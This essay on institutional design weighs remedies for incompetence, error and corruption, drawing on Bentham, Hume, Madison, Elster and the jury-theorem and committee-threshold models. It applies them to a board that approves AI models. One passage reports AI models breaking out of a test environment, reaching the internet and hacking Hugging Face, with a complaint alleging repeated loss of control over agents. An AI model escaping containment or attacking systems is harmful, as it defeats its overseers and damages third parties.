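# Incompetence, Error or Corruption: Which Failures Should Institutions for Powerful Decisions Guard Against?

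## What are incompetence, error and corruption, and how can they be told apart?

Institutional design is the study of how an organisation's rules affect its decisions, including rules about who decides, by what vote, on what information and under whose supervision. Much of the subject concerns protection against bad decisions by people with great power, such as ministers, judges, central bankers and, more recently, the heads of companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Such people can fail for three main reasons. Incompetence is a lack of the knowledge, judgement or means that a task requires, which leads to frequent bad decisions that an able person would have avoided. Honest error is a wrong decision by an able, well-motivated person, caused by limited information, chance or an unnoticed bias. Corruption is the use of entrusted power for ends other than its proper purpose,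 from taking bribes to seizing more power. A remedy for one kind of failure may not address another. For example, training can teach an official to read a balance sheet but does not stop bribery, which calls for other measures, such as an anti-bribery law.

Incompetence, error and corruption can look alike from outside. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes, among other measures, that a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) have a board of technical experts with legal power to approve or refuse the training of new models. Suppose a board like this also decides which models to release. It approves a model, and within a month criminals use it to break into hospital networks.

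Perhaps the members could not interpret the test report. The testers had given the model an hour per task, while criminals would give it weeks, and nobody on the board knew enough to ask about the difference. Or perhaps the members were experts and the tests were thorough, but the danger came from a technique that nobody had yet invented. Or perhaps the members understood the report's warnings and approved the model anyway, because they held shares that would rise when it was released. In all three cases, the public sees a report, a meeting and a vote in favour.

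### Bentham's three aptitudes

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, worked out a vocabulary for these differences in essays of 1822, later published as *First Principles Preparatory to Constitutional Code* (1989). He called fitness for office "aptitude" and divided it into three branches. Schofield (2022) explains in *Intellectual Aptitude and the General Interest in Bentham's Democratic Thought* that officials have intellectual aptitude when they have the knowledge and judgement to promote the general interest, moral aptitude when they are motivated to promote it, and active aptitude when they perform the relevant actions. Knowledge and judgement are separate here, since a board member can know every test result and still misjudge how far to rely on the results.

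In Bentham's terms, incompetence is mostly a shortage of intellectual aptitude, and sometimes of active aptitude, as when an inspector neglects to do an inspection. Corruption is a shortage of moral aptitude. The scheme has no place for honest error because Bentham was grading officials, and an official's grade does not settle whether a particular decision was right. Even an official with all three aptitudes in full will go wrong when the evidence is misleading.

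James Madison (1788) had drawn a similar line a generation earlier in *The Federalist 62*, an essay defending the proposed United States Constitution. He wrote that good government needs fidelity to the happiness of the people and knowledge of how to achieve it. He thought that most governments lack the fidelity and that American governments had paid too little attention to the knowledge. He blamed much of the country's trouble on blunders that came from "the heads rather than the hearts" of those who made them. This was a politician's judgement, since he offered no count of these blunders and was arguing for a senate with long terms.

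*Bentham on the Identification of Interests* (Schofield, 1996) quotes a manuscript of April 1821 in which Bentham argued that talent in a badly motivated official lowers the total of aptitude, because abler officials can more easily sacrifice the public's good to their own. Shortages of the different aptitudes therefore do not simply add up. A corrupt chair who understands AI testing knows which test would expose the danger and can keep it off the schedule, whereas one with no technical training might just sign the approval and leave an obvious gap for an auditor to find. Recruiting better experts, the natural remedy for incompetence, therefore makes matters worse on a board whose members are already badly motivated. The argument assumes that private and public interests conflict in the decision at hand. Where they coincide, expertise is still useful even in a selfish official.

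A remedy for corruption can likewise cause incompetence. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, from the research organisation Forethought, compares a joint project of several countries with a US-only one. The joint project would constrain each country's power more and so reduce the risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship. It would also be more bureaucratic, which could lead to incompetence and, as a result, to a takeover by the AI systems.

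### Wrong approvals, wrong refusals and shared mistakes

False approval means accepting a proposal that the body should have refused, as the board did in the example. False refusal means refusing a proposal that it should have accepted, such as a model that would have helped hospitals find security flaws in their networks before criminals did. Incompetence, error and corruption can each produce either result. A board that does not understand a model may refuse it out of fear, and a rival company can pay for a refusal as easily as a developer can pay for an approval. False refusals are harder to notice because nobody sees what the refused model would have done.

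This matters because many safeguards work by making approval harder, and an extra veto stops good proposals along with bad ones. Madison admitted that requiring the Senate's approval, so that a law needed a majority of the states' representatives as well as the people's, might "in some instances be injurious as well as beneficial". He accepted this harm because he thought American governments made too many laws. A reader who thinks governments pass too few good laws can follow his reasoning and still reject his conclusion.

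Errors in a group can also be independent or shared. Errors are independent when one member's mistake gives no reason to expect the same mistake from another. On a committee of five, the other members can then outvote one who has misread the evidence. Errors are shared when several members make the same mistake because they rely on the same information, assumptions or advisers. If all five read the same flawed test report, their majority decision is little more reliable than one member's vote. The order of voting can have a similar effect. In *Institutional Cures for Cognitive Ailments*, a review of the political theorist Jon Elster's work on how institutions can remove obstacles to good decisions, Barber mentions people who vote in public one after another, so that early votes sway later ones.

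### Borderline cases

A board member who owns shares in the company might sincerely conclude that its model is safe, without noticing that a wish has steered their judgement. This is now called motivated reasoning, and Bentham called the result "interest-begotten prejudice". In *A Table of the Springs of Action*, he traced whatever goes wrong in people's opinions and conduct to four causes: inborn weakness of intellect, adopted prejudice, conscious self-interest, and prejudice that self-interest has produced without the person noticing. He thought the word "error" unfit for distinguishing misjudgement from misconduct, because people used it for both.

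Elster, in *Securities Against Misrule*, describes how this works in politics. People attached to a policy search for a causal theory or statistical model that supports it, then present the policy as its conclusion. He places the habit on a continuum between deception and self-deception, usually closer to self-deception.

By the definitions above, the shareholder on the board has made an honest error, since the bias went unnoticed. Yet the usual remedies for honest error do little here, because more evidence gives such a member more material to choose from. Punishment, a usual remedy for corruption, does not deter someone who sees no wrongdoing in their own conduct. Taking away the shares, or barring the member from the vote, would deal with the cause whether or not the member was sincere. The old rule that nobody may judge their own cause also guards against both honest error and corruption.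 Madison defended it in *Federalist 10* (1787) on the ground that interest will certainly bias a person's judgement and may well corrupt their integrity.

Negligence is hard to classify for another reason. Suppose a member could understand the test report and has no stake in the release, but does not read it. In Bentham's terms, the member lacks active aptitude, and whether this is incompetence or corruption depends on why the report went unread. A member with forty reports to read in a week lacks the means to do the job, which is incompetence, though perhaps more the institution's than the person's. A member who collects the salary and goes sailing instead of reading the reports is using the office for private ends, which is a small corruption even though nobody paid a bribe.

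Strong feeling can mislead people who are neither ignorant nor selfish. Madison thought that large single assemblies yield to sudden and violent passions, and he wanted a smaller senate with long terms to resist them. A board that approves a model overnight because it is alarmed by a rival's launch has made an honest error of this kind, and a week's delay would probably have helped it more than another briefing. But Barber objects to treating all passion as a fault. Anger at cruelty or pity for its victims can help a legislature notice facts it ought to respond to, and a cooling-off period may weaken a justified wish to act.

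Whole organisations can also serve the wrong ends without any bribe. Madison thought a group at least as unfit as a single person to judge a case in which it is a party. If every manager's bonus and reputation depend on the launch date, the safety review can become lax without anyone being paid to weaken it. Whether this counts as corruption depends on what the power is for, as Barber's criticism of Elster helps to show. Jurors with a financial stake in the verdict defeat the purpose of a jury, but a disabled legislator who would gain from a law against disability discrimination may understand its value better than colleagues do. Similarly, a company board that puts growth first is faithful to its office if the office exists to enrich shareholders, but not if the founders bound the company to the public good.

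### Why the outcome does not reveal the cause

Telling incompetence, error and corruption apart depends on what the decision-makers knew, what they could have known and what they wanted, and outsiders see little of this. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment, connected to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office accuses the company of "knowingly" developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot". In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, its spokesperson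 replied that the suit appears to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

The break-out is consistent with both Bonta's account of bad priorities and OpenAI's account of a hard problem common to the industry. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the complaint also alleges OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If many of those incidents came before July, OpenAI would have a weak defence in claiming that the break-out surprised it. But we cannot tell from the number alone whether managers ignored the problem, lacked the skill to fix it, or were working on something that nobody yet knew how to fix. No court has ruled on the claims.

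People who have done wrong also have good reason to plead error. Hennes, Leone and Miller (2008), in *The importance of distinguishing errors from irregularities in restatement research*, sorted companies' corrections to their published accounts into honest errors and irregularities, meaning intentional misstatements. Share prices fell 14 per cent for irregularities and 2 per cent for errors. Fraud-related class actions followed most of the irregularities and only one of the errors. Some of the gap may reflect larger sums in the fraud cases, but a manager who can pass off a fraud as a mistake still has a lot to gain. Accusers have an incentive to do the opposite and present errors as wrongdoing, since courts and voters tend to punish bad faith more harshly than honest mistakes.

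Researchers have sometimes got round the problem by looking at what people do with their own money. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) asked whether the mid-level managers who packaged and traded American mortgages in 2004–2006 knew that a housing crash was coming. Managers who knew would have been acting in bad faith at work, but would have been unlikely to buy a second home themselves. The researchers took names from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference, traced the managers' home purchases through public records, and compared them with those of stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and lawyers who did not practise real estate law. The managers bought second homes and moved to more expensive ones during the boom, and did not sell in time. Their housing investments did significantly worse than those of the comparison groups.

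That is good evidence that these managers did not see the crash coming, and it looks like an error shared across an industry. But Cheng and colleagues could not see the managers' other investments, which might have included bets against housing, and home purchases cannot show whether someone knew that a particular batch of subprime loans was bad. The managers could also have been sincere but incompetent. In an early draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that real estate lawyers had done better with their own homes than the managers had, so perhaps people with the right knowledge could have seen more. The published version leaves open whether even a fully rational person with the managers' information would have spotted the bubble.

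Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2008), in *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending*, separated the causes of overpayment across Italy's public sector. Some public bodies paid far more than others for equivalent standard goods; central government paid at least 22 per cent more than semi-autonomous agencies. Waste is active if the official who overpays benefits from it, for example through a bribe, and passive if the official does not, as when red tape raises the price. The researchers could test which kind was more likely because a national procurement agency offered the bodies an alternative to their usual suppliers. Officials on a supplier's payroll have a reason to stay with that supplier, while officials who overpay through inefficiency have a reason to switch. Inefficiency is therefore the better explanation if high-cost bodies are more likely to switch. On this reasoning, Bandiera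 and colleagues classed 83 per cent of the estimated waste as passive. The figure is for standard goods, and bribery may be more common where prices are harder to compare. It is also an average, so an auditor cannot use it to identify which offices were corrupt.

Both methods need many comparable choices and years of records. A board that rules on AI models makes few decisions, each different from the last, and it may have to make the next one long before any inquiry into the previous one has finished. Its designers have to choose a remedy while the cause of the last failure is still in dispute, and the wrong remedy can do harm. If Bentham was right, recruiting experts strengthens a corrupt board. According to Elster, regularly rotating members, an old protection against bribery, can make a body less competent.

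## Should institutions be designed as if every official were corrupt?

A designer who cannot find out why officials fail can assume the worst about all of them. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave this approach its best-known form in *Of the Independency of Parliament* in 1741. He took from earlier political writers the maxim that anyone planning a constitution should suppose every man "a knave" who acts only from private interest. The rules should then make serving the public profitable even for a knave. If this knave principle works, nobody needs to know whether an official behaves well from conscience or self-interest.

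### Hume and Madison on self-interested officials

Hume found it strange that the maxim that everyone should be presumed a knave could be true in politics but "false in fact", and he explained it by how people behave in groups. Honour restrains a person who acts alone, but party members can count on their own side's approval for anything that helps the party, and they soon learn to ignore their opponents. Majority voting adds to the problem, because if self-interest sways 51 members of an assembly of 100, the assembly will act as though all 100 were selfish. Both points concern groups, so they give much less reason to presume knavery in a single official who decides alone and in public.

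Hume's main example was the British House of Commons. It controlled grants of money, and by attaching conditions to them it could have taken every other power from the Crown. Hume argued that it did not because the Crown could give offices and honours to individual members, who would therefore lose out if the Commons triumphed. Critics called this influence corruption. Hume replied that, whatever they called it, some degree of it was necessary to preserve the balance, though he rejected private bribery. A member who votes with the Crown to get a post is using entrusted power for a private end. Hume was therefore relying on minor corruption to prevent a more serious kind, the seizure of all power by a single body.

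Alexander Hamilton, who wrote much of *The Federalist*, took the maxim directly from Hume, according to the National Constitution Center's introduction to the essay. His co-author James Madison turned it into a plan in *The Federalist 51* (1788). He wanted the members of each branch to depend as little as possible on the other branches for their appointment and pay. He also wanted to tie their personal interest to the rights of their office, so that an ambitious senator would defend the Senate's powers against an ambitious president. He described this as using rival interests to make up for "the defect of better motives". He considered the government's dependence on the people the main control on it, and called the rest "auxiliary precautions".

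The knave principle concerns officials' motives, not their ability, and a corrupt official can be very capable. A rule that rewards good decisions does not help an official who cannot tell which decisions are good or who relies on misleading evidence. Rivals may still help incidentally, since they are as willing to expose a mistake as a crime.

### Why the worst case might deserve extra weight

In *The Reason of Rules*, the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan (1985) defend the principle without assuming that most officials are selfish. They compare a constitution to a building contract. A customer who thought a builder was dishonest would hire someone else, but the customer's lawyer still drafts the contract as if the builder were dishonest, because the contract exists to cover that possibility.

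This shows why a designer should consider knaves, but not how much weight to give them. For that, Brennan and Buchanan argue that bad conduct does disproportionate harm, and they illustrate the point with monopolies. Suppose that half of all monopolists charge the price that maximises their profit, and the other half charge the lower price that competition would have produced. Anyone who had to predict a monopolist's price would do best to guess halfway between the two. But the halfway price is a poor guide to the harm that monopolies do. If the demand curve is a straight line, the loss to society is

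W = ½ · s · (c − q)²

where q is the monopolist's output, c is the output under competition, and s is the steepness of the demand curve. The loss grows with the square of the shortfall in output. If a profit-maximiser causes a loss of 100, a monopolist who behaved halfway between the two types would cause a loss of 25. The true average is 50, because half the monopolists cause a loss of 100 and half cause none. A designer who went by average conduct would underestimate the harm by half.

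The same formula shows how much extra suspicion the argument supports. A single imaginary monopolist who caused the true average loss of 50 would stand about 71 per cent of the way from the competitive output to the worst case. If only one monopolist in ten maximised profit, the true average loss would be 10, while average conduct would suggest a loss of 1. The imaginary monopolist would then stand about 32 per cent of the way to the worst case. The designer should therefore be more suspicious than average conduct warrants, but much less suspicious than if everyone were a knave. Brennan and Buchanan accept that the right model lies only somewhat closer to the worst case than the average does, though they think the pure profit-maximiser may be near enough, an approximation that would overstate the harm tenfold if one monopolist in ten were a knave.

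They also give reasons to expect more knaves in office than in the general population. If a government auctioned a monopoly, the person who meant to exploit it most fully would be among the highest bidders. They argue that political office similarly attracts people who highly value power over others. Selfishness can also spread, because a few knaves can make many decent people behave like knaves in self-defence. In one of their examples, two people each gain by exploiting the other but do better if both hold back. A mildly generous person, who values a dollar in someone else's pocket at ten cents, will hold back only if they can expect at least 90 per cent of the people they meet to do the same.

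### Testing the premises

The worst-case argument depends on four premises. Harm must rise faster than conduct worsens. Restraining honest officials must do less harm than it prevents. The restraints must constrain what officials do, and they must not make officials' motives worse.

In the monopoly example, accelerating harm follows from the shape of the demand curve. The example also limits how much good a monopolist can do, since none can do better than the competitive outcome. Political power has no such limit, and a leader who prevents a war may do as much good as a bad leader does harm. The premise is most plausible where harm is hard to undo. A president who cancels elections can stay in office and do more damage, whereas a good president's successor can reverse the good work. The premise is least plausible for petty abuses such as padding expenses, where an official who pads twice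 as much does roughly twice the harm.

The formula also contains no term for motive. A monopolist who cut output through bad arithmetic would cause the same loss as one who did it for profit. If harm accelerates, the case for assuming that every official is incompetent is therefore as strong as the case for assuming that every official is corrupt. Brennan and Buchanan do not go this far, because they want rules that make private interest serve the public. But a designer with limited money and patience has to ask which worst case is more likely. In the Italian purchasing data, rules aimed at bribe-takers would have missed most of the waste.

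Restraint has a cost too, as Brennan and Buchanan acknowledge. A rule requiring a balanced budget stops politicians from running up deficits to win votes, but it may also stop a far-sighted government from borrowing to steady the economy. Let p be the chance that an official is a knave, H the harm that a restraint prevents if so, and C the good that it prevents if the official is honest. The restraint is worth having only if

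p · H > (1 − p) · C

With one knave in a hundred, H must be more than 99 times C. This condition is easy to meet if the knave would abolish elections and the restraint only delays honest officials by a week, but hard to meet if the knave would only overcharge for stationery. A designer who supposes every official is a knave sets p at 1, which makes the right-hand side zero, so every restraint seems to have no downside. Applying the knave principle literally therefore leads to false refusals, because it leaves out honest officials with good proposals.

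Farrant and Paganelli (2005), in *Are Two Knaves Better Than One?*, question whether the restraints would work. They quote Buchanan's exchange with Richard Musgrave, an economist with more faith in government. Buchanan asked whether Musgrave would want a muzzle on a pet tiger in case it bit somebody. By Buchanan's account, Musgrave replied that he might want the tiger to eat the grass. Farrant and Paganelli object that, unlike a muzzle, a constitutional rule works only if people enforce it. If everyone is a knave, the enforcers are knaves too and need a reason to enforce it. They conclude that Buchanan assumes knaves in everyday politics but implicitly relies on angels to write and enforce the constitution.

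They think Hume avoids this difficulty because, in their reading, nobody designed the British constitution; it grew out of centuries of conflict between selfish parties, and selfishness also keeps it going. But Hume himself wrote that the Crown could manage the Commons when it had the help of "the honest and disinterested part of the house". So even his favourite example needed some members who did not have to be bought. If every design needs a few such people, it matters a lot whether rules written for knaves drive them out or change them.

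### Do rules for knaves make knaves?

The Swiss economist Bruno Frey thinks institutions designed as if every official were corrupt can change people for the worse. In *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues*, Frey (1997) argued that laws which express distrust can destroy the goodwill of citizens and politicians towards the state. He thought a constitution should be strict enough to deter exploitation while still conveying a basic trust.

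Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001), in *Trusting Constitutions*, explain how this "crowding out" might work. People who feel controlled have less reason to motivate themselves, because the outside pressure already gives them a motive. People whose goodwill goes unrecognised lose self-esteem and, with it, some of their motivation. Frey and colleagues expect the damage to be greatest where people have no say in the rule and deal closely with whoever enforces it. A rule that people see as supporting them can instead strengthen their motivation.

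Crowding out is a problem for the worst-case argument because it can increase the number of knaves. If ten of 100 officials are knaves who each do 100 units of harm, the total harm is 1,000. A new rule that halves the harm each knave can do reduces the total to 500. But if the rule also turns ten honest officials into knaves, the total returns to 1,000 and the institution has ten fewer honest officials.

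In the best-known field experiment on the subject, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied parents who collected their children late from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Six centres introduced a fine for lateness, while others did not. Lateness roughly doubled at the centres with the fine. These centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but lateness stayed at its new level. A common explanation is that parents had felt an obligation to the staff, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy.

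The strength of a control also seems to matter. In a laboratory experiment on contracts, Bohnet, Frey and colleagues varied the chance that a promise would be enforced. Their model predicted that people would keep their agreements when enforcement was strong or weak, but not when it was moderate, and the results supported this. On this evidence, a moderate control may be worse than a strict one or almost none.

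Frey and colleagues also looked for crowding out in tax evasion. Using figures for 1965, 1970 and 1978, they compared Swiss cantons where citizens decided many matters by referendum with cantons that left more to elected representatives. After controlling for tax rates, incomes and other influences, they found that the share of income hidden from tax authorities was 7.7 percentage points below the average for all cantons in the most directly democratic cantons, and about four points above it in those that relied most on representatives. Neither the frequency of audits nor the size of fines had a statistically significant effect. However, the cantons did not adopt their constitutions at random, and those with honest taxpayers may have been more willing to trust citizens with referendums.

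This evidence applies poorly to powerful officials. The Haifa parents faced a small fine over a small convenience, and nobody in either experiment stood to gain control of a country. A fine also lets people pay to misbehave, whereas a veto blocks the misconduct. The Swiss results concern citizens, and they may even support restraints on politicians, because referendums let voters overrule the people they have elected, and the cantons that trusted their taxpayers most also left their politicians the least freedom.

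The conditions Frey and colleagues give support the same conclusion. A constitutional limit is impersonal and usually older than anyone it binds, and ministers accept it in advance by taking office. Such a limit should cause less resentment than a supervisor who checks an employee's work every hour. If crowding out is a danger on a board that approves AI models, it is probably greater among the testers than at the top. A tester who suspects a problem that isn't on any checklist has to want to pursue it, and close surveillance could weaken that motivation.

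### Designing first for people who comply

In *Institutional Design and Rational Choice* (1996) and later work, the philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes rules aimed at the worst people from rules aimed at ordinary people, who are willing to comply but open to corruption. Tena-Sánchez (2011), in *Exploring Mechanisms of Institutional Design wich Promote Compliance*, explains why Pettit prefers to start with the ordinary people. A library user does not normally weigh the chance of stealing a book unnoticed, but a harsh penalty can prompt them to do so. A worker who has to watch the clock under threat of punishment learns when nobody is checking. Severe rules also suggest that other people must be cheating. Once fear is the only motive left, people will cheat whenever they expect to get away with it, so heavier penalties can reduce compliance.

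Pettit's alternative begins with screening. Before setting any punishment, the designer removes people who have a strong reason to misbehave, as courts do when they exclude a juror with an interest in the case, without accusing anyone of dishonesty. Screening can also add options, for example by giving people a way to complain or a parliament access to expert advice. The designer then introduces mild sanctions that honest people will not find insulting, and reserves harsher ones for those who keep offending. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite describe such a scale for business regulation as a pyramid. A regulator starts by persuading a firm to comply and moves up a level only when gentler measures fail, with the loss of the firm's licence at the top.

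Screening fits the knave principle well, since it works on knaves too. The gradual scale is harder to apply to people with great power, because it depends on someone being able to punish the next offence. A factory that breaks a safety rule will still be subject to the regulator next month, but a president who uses the army to cancel an election may leave nobody able to impose the next penalty. For offences that remove the enforcer, the strongest restraint has to be in place from the beginning, even if it offends honest officials. Pettit's order suits recoverable failures, such as late reports, careless inspections and minor conflicts of interest.

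In *Motivation, Agency, and Public Policy*, the British economist Julian Le Grand called public-spirited people "knights" and self-interested ones "knaves", and looked for incentives that would appeal to both. One example was a scheme that gave family doctors in Britain a budget for their patients' hospital care and let them spend any savings on their practices. Knights could use the money to treat patients better, while knaves could enjoy nicer premises. Such arrangements avoid the insult that worries Frey and Pettit, but they are hard to devise when the public interest requires decision-makers to refuse something and they gain nothing by refusing, as when a board should reject a profitable but dangerous model.

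### Elster's alternative: protect the decision from distortion

Elster's *Securities Against Misrule* offers a different approach, which also covers some honest errors. Following Bentham, Elster argues that institutional design should only protect decisions from self-interest, passion, prejudice and bias, and then accept whatever the decision-makers choose. Economists usually take an objective as given instead and look for incentives that will lead strategic, self-interested people to it, as Austen-Smith (2015) explains in a review essay on the book.

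Elster rejects designing institutions to produce good outcomes, because philosophers disagree about which outcomes are good and social scientists disagree about which institutions produce them. He calls this a double indeterminacy. He says the *Financial Times* had probably published dozens of theories of the financial crisis, with as many remedies, and that their number should lower our confidence in all of them. He also doubts attempts to pick good decision-makers or weed out bad ones. One famous American defence lawyer preferred older jurors as more charitable, while another preferred younger ones as more tolerant.

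Instead he would control what decision-makers know and what other people know about them. Courts often keep a defendant's criminal record from the jury. Some orchestras hear auditions without knowing the player's sex. A politician whose investments are in a blind trust cannot tell which decision would raise their value. Making votes secret or public, which affects bribery, is another way to control what people know. Other measures concern food and drink. A Minnesota handbook tells jurors not to drink alcohol during breaks in a trial, and one historian claimed that the French revolutionary assembly of 1789 decided to hold important votes on an empty stomach.

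These devices limit opportunities, whereas Hume and Madison focused mostly on incentives. A blind trust therefore works whether or not the politician is sincere, and so would taking away a board member's shares. It is also less insulting than a penalty, especially if it applies to everyone.

Barber objects that Elster cannot identify the distortions without a view of what the institution is for. This is easy to miss with a jury, because nearly everyone agrees that it should convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. People disagree much more about the purpose of a legislature. Voting in public one after another is a fault in a jury, but a legislator who only mildly opposes a measure might reasonably join the emerging majority if part of the legislature's job is to build consensus. Similarly, many people think representatives should favour their own country's citizens, and some think they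 owe special duties to their own ethnic group, so whether such partiality counts as prejudice or loyalty is a moral question about the office.

Barber's objection seems right, but it may not undermine most of Elster's devices. A designer can often agree with others on a rough purpose without settling what a good outcome would be in each case. Members of a board that approves AI models could disagree about how much risk is acceptable and still agree that the price of a member's shares should not decide the matter. Elster says in a footnote that defining a good outcome is not a problem when the aim is to find a factual truth, as in a jury's verdict. Elster's doubts about social science are harder to limit, because blind trusts and fasting assemblies also rest on causal theories about how knowledge or wine affects judgement, and his scepticism ought to extend to those theories.

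A larger gap is that Elster says little about ability. He says that he deals with expert decisions only occasionally, because his subject is democratic decisions by ordinary citizens, and he mentions only briefly that central banks choose committee members for their competence. Yet his favourite device, keeping decision-makers ignorant of certain facts, is risky when the decision depends on detailed knowledge. For example, a board that judged a model without knowing which company had built it could not consider the company's record of hiding test results, which might be the most important fact in the case.

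Madison faced this conflict over the courts. His principle required the people to choose judges directly, so that no other branch helped appoint them. He made an exception because judges need unusual qualifications, and he thought they should be chosen by whichever method best secured those. He expected permanent tenure to end any sense of dependence on whoever had appointed them. But it also keeps a bad judge on the bench if the method of choosing fails.

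## How do designs for honest but mistaken decision-makers work?

Honest decision-makers still make mistakes. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, observes that bad motives cannot explain every bad decision, since even people who work for themselves make bad decisions. They do so because their time and ability are limited. Most designs against honest error therefore have several people judge the same proposal and combine their verdicts, so that one person's mistake does not decide the outcome.

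### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French philosopher and mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known result about combining verdicts, his jury theorem, in 1785. It applies when a group chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct, and the members err independently and have the same chance, above one half, of being right. A larger group is then more likely to be right than a smaller one, provided both have an odd number of members, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. If each member is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote among five members is right 68 per cent of the time, and one among 101 is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each member is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote among 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time.

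The assumption of equal ability matters because a panel whose members differ in ability can be less accurate than its best member. If one expert is right 80 per cent of the time and two colleagues are each right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote of the three is right only 74 per cent of the time.

Independence is harder to secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that votes may not be independent even when members do not influence one another. A secret ballot stops members from copying each other, but they will still share errors if they heard the same lying witness or learned the same faulty method.

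Theorists can restore independence by considering each state of the evidence separately. Once we know that the witness is lying, we learn nothing more about one juror's error from another's. But this undermines the assumption of competence, because people faced with a convincing liar are more often wrong than right. Suppose the evidence is sound in nine cases out of ten, and each member is then right 80 per cent of the time. In the tenth case the evidence is misleading, and each member is right only 30 per cent of the time. One member is right in 75 per cent of all cases, and a majority of five in 86 per cent. Even a very large group can't get much above 90 per cent, because larger groups are more likely to be wrong when the evidence is misleading.

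### How many approvals should a proposal need?

Condorcet's theorem treats all mistakes alike. A board that approves AI models might think it far worse to release a dangerous model than to hold back a useful one, and would then want more than a bare majority. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out how much more. In their model, the members of a committee all want the same thing but judge imperfectly, and each reports only a yes or a no. Each member approves a good proposal with probability p₁ and a bad one with the lower probability p₂, independently of the others. The committee has n members, and a proposal passes if at least k of them approve. The probability that it passes is

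h(k, n, p) = Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. Each term is the chance of exactly j approvals, and the sum runs from k approvals to n. Putting p₁ into the formula gives h₁, the share of good proposals that pass, and p₂ gives h₂, the share of bad ones.

Let α be the proportion of proposals that are good, z₁ the gain from approving a good one and z₂ the loss from approving a bad one. The committee's expected gain per proposal is αz₁h₁ − (1 − α)z₂h₂. Dividing this by αz₁, which the committee cannot change, leaves a simpler quantity to maximise:

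h₁ − βh₂, where β = (1 − α)z₂ / (αz₁)

The stakes ratio β is the expected loss from approving every bad proposal divided by the expected gain from approving every good one. At β = 1, a committee that approved everything would break even. β is 100 if half the proposals are good and a bad one does 100 times as much harm as a good one does good, or if nine in ten are good and a bad one does 900 times as much harm. A perfect committee would score 1, and one that refused everything would score 0.

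Take five members who each approve a good proposal with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3.

| Approvals needed (k) | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved | Best when β is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.832 | 0.002 and 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.993 | 0.472 | 0.02 and 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.942 | 0.163 | 0.17 and 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.737 | 0.031 | 1.5 and 14 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.002 | 14 and 135 |

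A simple majority is therefore best at β = 1, four approvals at β = 10 and unanimity at β = 100. Sah explains that the best threshold is the smallest number of approvals that makes a proposal worth accepting. An approval is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, times as likely for a good proposal as for a bad one, and a refusal is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, times as likely. Multiplying the figures for all five votes shows how strongly they favour the proposal. Three approvals and two refusals favour it by 1.5 to 1, four and one by 14 to 1, and five approvals by 135 to 1. The committee should accept whenever the product exceeds β.

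Each extra approval multiplies the weight of evidence by about nine, so a designer who knows β only to within a factor of ten will usually set the threshold at most one vote too high or too low. This margin is useful for a body that rules on new technology, where nobody can measure β precisely. But if β is above 135, even a unanimous vote is too weak to justify approval, and the committee should refuse everything. Sah and Stiglitz excluded this case by assuming that some threshold makes the committee worth having.

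At β = 100, unanimity is the best rule for five members, but it also rejects two-thirds of good proposals, and the committee scores only 0.085. Fifteen equally able members who needed 11 approvals would pass 84 per cent of good proposals and fewer than one in a thousand bad ones, scoring 0.77. Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2019), in *Accuracy of Verdicts under Different Jury Sizes and Voting Rules*, similarly describe large juries without unanimity and small juries with it as alternative ways to get accurate verdicts. However, larger bodies cost more to run, and the gain depends on all 15 members making their mistakes independently.

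A committee with more accurate members may need fewer approvals. Suppose β is 10 and the five members are equally likely to make either kind of mistake. If they are right 80 per cent of the time, the committee should require four approvals, but if they are right 95 per cent of the time, three are enough. If a designer recruits more accurate members but still requires four approvals, the committee will reject more good proposals than it would with three, for little extra safety.

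### Hierarchies and polyarchies

Sah and Stiglitz compare committees with two other ways of arranging the same people. In a hierarchy, a proposal moves up level by level and passes only if every level approves. In a polyarchy, it goes from one decision-maker to another until somebody approves it or everybody has refused. A market for new products resembles a polyarchy, because an inventor turned away by one firm can try another.

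A five-level hierarchy passes the same proposals as a five-member committee that needs unanimity, and a five-member polyarchy passes the same ones as a committee that needs a single approval. The workloads differ, because all five committee members study every proposal, whereas a hierarchy stops at the first refusal and a polyarchy at the first approval. With the figures above, the hierarchy needs on average 1.4 evaluations for a bad proposal and 3.4 for a good one, while the polyarchy needs 2.8 and 1.2. A hierarchy therefore needs few evaluations when most proposals are bad. But it may be slow, since each level waits for the one below, while committee members can all work at once.

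Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, suggest choosing between a two-person hierarchy and a two-person polyarchy by looking at the proposals on which the two people disagree. A polyarchy accepts these proposals and a hierarchy rejects them, so the hierarchy is better if they lose money on average. For members with the abilities in the example, that happens when β is above about 0.76. Stricter judges would change the answer. Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, show that at β = 1 the polyarchy does better whenever p₁ + p₂ is less than 1, because judges who approve so little reject many good ideas that should get a second review.

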